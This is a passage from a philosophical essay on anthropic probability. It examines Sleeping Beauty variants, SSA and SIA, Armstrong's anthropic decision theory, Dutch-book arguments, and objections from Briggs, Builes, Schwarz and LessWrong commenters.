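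If the coin lands tails, a Beauty who takes total responsibility counts the gain from buying the coupon as 2(1 − *x*), and one who divides responsibility counts it as 1 − *x*. A Beauty who follows SSA and takes total responsibility therefore values the purchase at 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*). One who follows SIA and divides responsibility values it at 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*). Both will pay up to £2/3.

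| Highest price for the coupon | Total responsibility | Divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | £2/3 | £1/2 |
| SIA | £4/5 | £2/3 |

If Beauty buys at 66p and refuses at 67p, an observer can't tell whether she is a halfer who counts both purchases or a thirder who counts one. This is because SIA multiplies a world's weight by its number of copies, and divided responsibility divides by the same number. Armstrong concluded that if the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 never shows up in Beauty's behaviour, it is hard to see what the difference means. In his 2012 report *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough*, he complains that the literature overrates anthropic probabilities and neglects other factors, such as whether copies see their actions as linked.

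The equivalence has limits. A critic on LessWrong designed an incubator with signs on the walls, each of which rules out one room. Copies who see different signs still have to choose a coupon jointly. He calculated that SSA with total responsibility favours one coupon and SIA with divided responsibility the other. Armstrong restored the match by letting SSA's reference class include everyone the incubator had created. The critic replied that SSA then gives no single answer, and Armstrong agreed that this was the old reference class problem.

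A person may also have independent reasons for choosing a column of the table. Under *causal decision theory*, she counts only what her own act brings about, and buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause her to buy one on Tuesday. This favours divided responsibility. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that when payoffs add up across wakings, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximizes her expected total, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't. Halfers do better with *evidential decision theory*, which also counts what an act indicates about the acts of other copies. If we know which decision theory Beauty accepts, we can work out her probability from her top price, so Armstrong's argument applies only when we don't know which one she accepts.

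The £4/5 in the corner of the table is a mistake on anyone's view, because it counts the second copy twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. A Beauty who used this figure would buy at 75p, although on Sunday she would have expected that policy to lose her 12.5p. *Anthropics: my understanding/explanation and takes* warns that anyone who combines SIA with control over all her copies is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. It recommends giving up anthropic probabilities and using ADT.

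### Whether anthropic probabilities exist

Armstrong has changed his mind about this several times. He once favoured SIA, and the 2011 paper was neutral. In *Anthropics made easy?*, posted on 14 June 2018, he held that the odds stay at 50-50 but that Beauty, following decision theory, will mostly behave as if tails had a probability of 2/3. He soon marked this part of the post as obsolete.

Five days later, in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, he argued that anthropic probability isn't a coherent concept. Against SIA, he imagines a machine that duplicates you after a coin toss, immediately if the coin lands tails and after a minute if it lands heads. During that minute SIA makes tails twice as likely as heads, and afterwards it makes them equally likely, so you know in advance which way your opinion about a past toss will move. Against SSA, he imagines a lever that creates more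 copies of you, but only if the coin landed heads. Suppose there is one copy if the coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails, and you know you are the last one made so far. SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 for heads. If the lever would add ninety-nine copies, pulling it changes the odds to 10 to 1 for tails, even though the coin has already landed.

Readers were less troubled by the paradoxes than Armstrong was. One called them mild and was willing to accept them. Another argued that duplication destroys information, because you know beforehand that you are the original and afterwards you don't, so it isn't surprising that your opinion changes predictably. Armstrong replied that the later copies remember everything the earlier self knew. But they can't know whether they were that earlier self or were copied from it, so the reader's argument seems stronger.

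By December 2018, in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, Armstrong had softened his denial that anthropic probabilities exist to the claim that they depend on preferences. On 14 January 2019, he withdrew the denial in *Anthropic probabilities: answering different questions*. He wrote, "Yes Virginia, anthropic probabilities exist," and said that different ones answer different questions.

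He explains the questions by repeating an experiment many times. Each run creates, with equal probability, a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with ω copies. The first question is what share of your copies are in large universes. In the long run this is ω/(1 + ω), which is SIA's probability. The second is what share of the universes that contain a version of you are large. This is half, which is SSA's probability. The third is the same as the second but counts only universes that contain an *exact* copy of you, so the answer changes as the copies see different things and stop being exact. This question corresponds to *full non-indexical conditioning*, Radford Neal's rule that you update on the fact that someone with precisely your experiences exists.

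This gives preferences a smaller role than they had in December. The share of copies in large universes is a frequency that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Preferences only determine which frequency is useful. A total utilitarian needs to know where most of the copies are, while an average utilitarian needs to know which universe is likely. On Armstrong's new view, ADT works because it automatically picks out the relevant question.

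In May 2021 he published a fuller version, with an example that shows why the questions are easy to confuse. You drive into a dark tunnel that sends you into one of two lanes, and you hear on the radio that there is one car in the left lane and ninety-nine in the right. The probability that you are in the left lane is 1/100, whether you count drivers across all possible worlds or take averages world by world. If instead a coin toss puts one person in the tunnel on heads and ninety-nine on tails, counting people still gives heads a probability of 1/100, but averaging over worlds gives 1/2. Because the two methods agree in cases like the first, someone who has met only those cases has never had to decide which method she meant by "probability".

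The 2021 version also turns the choice of cost function into a question for the forecaster. If you say that something is true of you, do you want most of your copies to be right, or do you want your copies to be right in most universes? The first preference leads to SIA and the second to SSA. Almost the same question came up in June 2018, in the comments on the post about paradoxes.

Armstrong now finds SIA's question the more natural of the two. He went further in June 2021 in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, where he complains that Sleeping Beauty misleads people into thinking that anthropic reasoning is about complicated cases with many duplicates. Without exact duplicates, SIA just treats your existence as evidence and favours the theories that made it more likely.

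## Objections to deriving probability from a choice of costs

If SIA just treats one's existence as evidence, it isn't obvious why the cost of a wrong prediction should matter. Philosophers and LessWrong readers have objected to including costs, for several reasons.

### A penalty that distorts the forecast

Take an ordinary fair coin and a single forecaster, who stays awake and has no copies. She pays the quadratic penalty, except that it doubles if the coin lands tails. If she gives heads a probability of *p*, her expected cost is

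1/2 × (1 − *p*)² + 1/2 × 2*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 1/3. Nobody would say that she believes 1/3. She believes 1/2, and she shades her announcement because mistakes on tails are expensive. But a Beauty who adds up her costs has to minimize exactly the same expression. If the best announcement isn't the lone forecaster's probability, the same sum can't show that it is Beauty's.

The doubled penalty is an improper scoring rule. A forecaster whose actual probability is *q* does best to announce *q*/(2 − *q*), so she would announce 1/2 if her actual probability were 2/3. Anyone who knew about the doubling could calculate her actual probability from the one she announced, and the objector wants to do the same with Beauty.

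In *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, the LessWrong user Ape in the coat makes a similar complaint about the incubator. A thirder who counts a right answer twice on tails, because two people give it, is measuring the expected utility of the answer, not the probability of the coin. Ape in the coat adds that if tails really were twice as likely as heads, and Beauty still counted every guess, her best answer for heads would be 1/5. That is correct, but it isn't a problem for SIA, whose formula counts the copies only once and also gives 1/5 for a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

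The best reply to the doubled-penalty objection is that Beauty's stake is the same at every guess. She faces a proper scoring rule each time she wakes, and only the number of guesses depends on the coin. In a long series of experiments, a third of her guesses follow heads, so her 1/3 matches a frequency. The lone forecaster's 1/3 does not, because she guesses only once per toss. If guesses are the right thing to count, averaging distorts Beauty's forecast by halving the penalty for each mistake on tails.

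In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, the thesis that includes *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs (2009) considers the worry that the wrong measure will reward unwarranted beliefs, and finds that it can count against either measure. Beauty's mistake on Monday doesn't cause her mistake on Tuesday, which is a reason to weight every awakening equally. But there is also a reason to weight every world equally, because her mistake on Monday is conclusive evidence that she makes the same one on Tuesday. The doubled penalty proves that a cost-minimizing number need not be anyone's probability, but it doesn't show which of Beauty's two numbers is distorted.

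### Betting on doom and believing in it

A second objection is that Armstrong explains how people should act but not what they should believe. The Doomsday argument is a good test. Suppose humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, with equal ordinary probability, and you are roughly the hundred-billionth. Under SSA, with every human in the reference class, you are a random pick from everyone who ever lives. You are then a thousand times more likely to have your birth rank if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end at 200 billion.

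Armstrong translated this into a decision in *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, a post from December 2018. A disaster in ten years' time has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and someone can consume resources now or in twenty years. Write *c* for the value of consuming now, *d* for the value of consuming later, *N* for the number of people who will ever live if the disaster happens and *M* for the number if it doesn't. A selfish person waits if *d* is more than twice *c*. An average utilitarian spreads each benefit over everyone who ever lives, so she waits only if

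1/2 × *d*/*M* > 1/2 × *c*/*N* + 1/2 × *c*/*M*, or *d* > *c* × (1 + *M*/*N*).

If *M* is a thousand times *N*, the later benefit has to be 1,001 times as large. A selfish person who accepted the Doomsday argument and so gave survival a probability of 1/1001 would demand the same ratio. But the average utilitarian still thinks the chance of disaster is 50%. She favours the earlier benefit because a benefit counts for more in a small population.

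One reader agreed that this explains why someone might bet on doom, but denied that it explains the Doomsday argument. That argument is an update on birth rank and doesn't depend on a preference for average or total utility, so someone can bet on doom without believing in it. Another reader complained that Armstrong was mixing up anthropics and morality, and said the two should have separate solutions.

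Another example in the post supports them. Adam and Eve want to sleep together but don't want a pregnancy. The snake tells them that a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants, so by SSA's reasoning it is extremely unlikely and they can go ahead. If they are average utilitarians who use ADT, they will also go ahead, because billions of descendants would dilute the harm of the pregnancy to almost nothing. As a commenter remarked, the SSA couple and the ADT couple would do the same thing for different reasons, since the first expects no pregnancy and the second thinks it quite likely but doesn't much mind.

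Armstrong answered that he had to bring in preferences, "because I don't see Anthropic probabilities as actually meaning anything." Once there are copies, somebody has to decide how to spread the cost of a mistake among them. The critic replied that this was a matter of individual preference and not of morality, and that one could simply report a probability and the number of repeats. Armstrong responded that ADT produces bets without difficulty, and that problems arise when people read those bets as probabilities.

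Another reader defended Armstrong with a case without copies. Agent A guesses how a fair coin landed. If A correctly says heads, A gets $100; if A correctly says tails, two strangers get $100 each. What A should say depends on what A values, and nobody thinks this is a defect in decision theory. This defence seems right about decisions, but the case also supports the critics, since A's probability for heads is 1/2 whatever A values. Decision theory normally starts from probabilities of this kind. Egoists, total utilitarians and people undecided about ethics can also all wonder whether humanity will end soon, and it would be strange if they had to settle their values first.

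The critics still have to explain what the evidence supports. Reporting 1/2 together with the number of repeats gives the two inputs that SSA and SIA share, without choosing between them. Calling the Doomsday argument an update on birth rank assumes SSA, because the chance of a given rank is 1/*N* only for a random pick from the *N* people who exist. SIA first multiplies the weight of each history by *N*, which cancels the 1/*N* and leaves the odds even. So the appeal to evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity. But the ambiguity doesn't show that preferences have to resolve it, and within a month Armstrong had retreated to the view that different probabilities are answers to different questions.

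### Whose accuracy Beauty should care about

Perhaps Beauty doesn't get to choose how to count errors. If the point of a belief is to be accurate, and this aim already determines whose accuracy counts, then her preferences are irrelevant.

Kierland and Monton think that in some cases only one way of counting inaccuracy is justified. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, they find no conclusive reason either to add up the inaccuracy of Beauty's opinions across awakenings or to average it. She may add because she wants all her opinions to be accurate and not only today's, or she may average because she is answerable only for the opinion she holds now and, not knowing which awakening this is, takes the average as her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy. But if God tosses the coin and, on tails, creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth, they allow only averaging, which gives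 1/2, because she shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate for the sake of someone else's.

Kierland and Monton also imagine that Beauty and any duplicate will suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy. A utilitarian Beauty then has an ethical reason to arrange on Sunday that she will believe 1/3. They aren't troubled by this, since ethical and epistemic goals can conflict. But the example counts against Armstrong's approach, because a cost function by itself doesn't distinguish pain from inaccuracy.

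Builes argues for averaging in both cases, from *time-slice rationality*. This principle says that what you should believe now does not depend directly on what you believe at other times, and that your beliefs at other times have the same standing as other people's. A Beauty who adds up only her own costs breaks this rule, because she answers 1/3 if the second awakening is hers and 1/2 if it is a duplicate's, though the cases differ only in whose awakening it is.

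To make this look odd, Builes imagines a surgeon replacing half of Beauty's body before the Tuesday awakening. If she is 50% confident that the person who wakes on Tuesday will be her, she should apparently give heads a probability of 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2. If she then reads metaphysics journals and her confidence drops to 25%, the probability should rise to 11/24. (Builes gives 3/8, which would fit a rise in confidence to 75%.) But reading about personal identity shouldn't change the probability she gives heads.

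This is a good argument against treating the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that Beauty should average the costs. She could be just as impartial by adding up the costs of all the copies, whoever they are, as Armstrong does. To rule that out, Builes relies on the claim that Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present opinion. But that claim is compatible with both 1/2 and 1/3. The expected cost of her present opinion is the sum of the costs at each awakening she might be in, weighted by her probability of being in it. If the weights are SSA's probabilities, which Builes uses, the best answer is 1/2, and if they are SIA's, it is 1/3.

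Both methods also have awkward consequences. Kierland and Monton consider the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. Someone who adds up the costs of all the duplicates will become nearly certain of this merely by waiting, however unlikely it seemed at first. Builes reports an objection to averaging from Titelbaum, who adds a second fair coin toss on Tuesday that affects nothing. On waking, a halfer must give "today's coin lands heads" a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, while a thirder gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Builes regards the halfer's result as a small embarrassment, because the proposition is only about "today".

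Schwarz also averages, but for nearly the opposite reason. Builes denies that earlier beliefs constrain later ones, but Schwarz thinks they do, which is why he has Beauty plan on Sunday. In his test case, a machine will teleport Fred to one moon if a coin lands heads and to two moons if it lands tails. If Fred adds the costs of everyone who steps out, he should plan to become 2/3 confident of tails. He knows on Sunday that he will have this confidence, but he doesn't have it yet, which violates *Reflection*, the principle that your present confidence should match the confidence you expect to have later.

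Schwarz also objects that adding makes it matter whether we write accuracy as a positive score or as a cost. Splitting into many people with poor beliefs beats remaining one person with excellent beliefs if we use positive scores, while one person with poor beliefs beats many with excellent ones if we use costs. This objection seems to apply the sum too broadly. It is a reason not to decide how many people to create by adding up their accuracy, but it doesn't affect a forecast made when the number of people is already fixed, since adding the same constant to every copy's score leaves the best *p* unchanged. Fred's case is harder to answer, and anyone who adds scores across copies has to accept that Reflection fails when people divide.

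Schwarz's most damaging claim against Armstrong is that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3 even though her best plan gives 1/2. The reasoning resembles Ackermans' without the dream, in that being awake rules out one of four equally likely possibilities. If both results are right, the number that minimizes expected cost isn't the probability that the evidence supports, and a choice of costs can't be what makes a number a probability. A thirder can easily avoid this conclusion, since the two numbers differ only because Schwarz averages the costs. Adding them gives 1/3, which agrees with the evidence, and the thirder may take this as a reason to add.

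### Bets that guarantee a loss

Outside anthropic problems, one standard reason for having coherent probabilities is that people without them are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. If this were true of halfers but not thirders, Beauty would have a reason to be a thirder that didn't depend on her preferences about copies.

Briggs discusses a Dutch book against halfers that Christopher Hitchcock devised. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that loses her $15 on heads and wins her $15 on tails. At each waking she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. (A tiny bonus on each bet makes her willing to accept.) She loses $5 either way, since heads gives −15 + 10 = −5 and tails, with two wakings, gives 15 − 10 − 10 = −5. The bookie must sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty. If he came only on Monday, she would know the day from his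 arrival and might refuse the bet.

The Dutch book against halfers works only if Beauty follows causal decision theory, and so considers one waking bet at a time. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory takes into account that if she accepts once on tails, she accepts twice. She values the waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and declines it. Briggs then constructs a Dutch book against thirders who reason evidentially. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 at each of the two wakings on tails. The thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she accepts it for a tiny bonus and loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

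Causal thirders and evidential halfers bet at the same odds, and Briggs proves that neither is vulnerable to Dutch books of this kind. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and add their inaccuracies, while evidential decision theorists should be halfers and average them. This would replace Armstrong's question about preferences with a question about decision theory. Briggs admits to conflating practical with epistemic rationality, but replies that most arguments for obeying the laws of probability rely on the same conflation.

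Armstrong answers that these arguments assume how much the copies value one another. They need one assumption to make the bettors on different days act as a single person, and another about how those bettors' gains combine. In Hitchcock's Dutch book, the sure loss on tails comes from adding Monday's $10 loss to Tuesday's. If Beauty counts the average of the two instead, she is $5 ahead on tails, and the loss is no longer certain. Armstrong thinks the arguments' failure to decide between SSA and SIA is among the best reasons for not using ordinary probability here at all.

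A Dutch book that Schwarz constructs against thirders supports this point. In it, the payoff on tails doesn't add up across the two days. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. When she wakes, she can say "deal". On heads this costs her $9. On tails it earns her a single $6, and only if she says it on both days. A thirder who is confident that she will say it both times values the deal at 1/3 × (−9) + 2/3 × 6 = $1. She accepts, and loses $1 overall whichever way the coin lands.

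Briggs has another argument for thirding that involves no bets. Suppose a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order that depends on a die. The colour she sees is not evidence about the coin. But a double halfer updates on the fact that somebody in the experiment sees red, which is certain on tails and has an even chance on heads. Her credence in heads therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and it would fall in the same way if she saw blue. Even without a friend, she could get close to 1/3 by tossing a coin ten times whenever she wakes and looking at the sequence. Thirders say 1/3 throughout. This is a serious objection to averaging only over the awakenings that fit Beauty's present evidence. If she averages over both awakenings, her answer stays at 1/2.

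### "What if I just want to be correct?"

One reader of Armstrong's 2021 post argued that they could try to get their own guesses right without considering anyone else's, because they experienced making those guesses and so knew which were theirs. The reader expected to see about as many heads as tails if they repeated the experiment many times, so their answer was 1/2. On this argument, the reader cared about neither of the aims for copies and did not have to choose between having most copies be right and having copies be right in most universes.

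A commenter on *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* makes the same argument with an example. Every night a coin is tossed, and you keep a tally of the results. On tails, an experimenter cuts you down the middle while you sleep and completes each half with cloned tissue, so that two people wake up with your memories. On heads, nothing happens. Another commenter replied that if every copy does this for a month, a randomly chosen copy's tally will show about twice as many tails as heads. In twenty runs of a simulation, the share of tails was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7.

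Both commenters are right about their own way of following "you". If you start with the original person and choose one successor at random at every split, each toss on that path is fair, so the expected numbers of heads and tails are equal. If you wait until the end and choose from everyone then alive, people with many tails in their past are more numerous. The expected share of tails under this second method is 1/2 after one night, about 0.52 after two, and approaches 2/3 as the number of nights grows. The objector's experience doesn't settle which method is correct, because all of these people remember being the original.

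The reply under the 2021 post was that scoring by experiments and scoring by guesses give different answers. The objector's method is legitimate, but it is still a way of scoring. Wanting only to be correct oneself is no more definite a goal than wanting only to do well oneself, and Armstrong's two kinds of selfish Beauty pay different prices for the same coupon.

The incubator has no original person to follow. Ape in the coat simulates it with a program that tosses the coin and, on tails, puts "me" in one of the two rooms at random. The program gives heads 1/2 of the time overall, and 2/3 of the time in runs that put me in Room 1. A commenter objected that the program should pick a room first and then check whether anyone is in it. Finding the room occupied would raise the probability of tails to 2/3, and learning that it was Room 1 would bring it back to 1/2. The first program assumes I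 was bound to exist, while the second assumes I might not have existed, and running them can't show which assumption is true.
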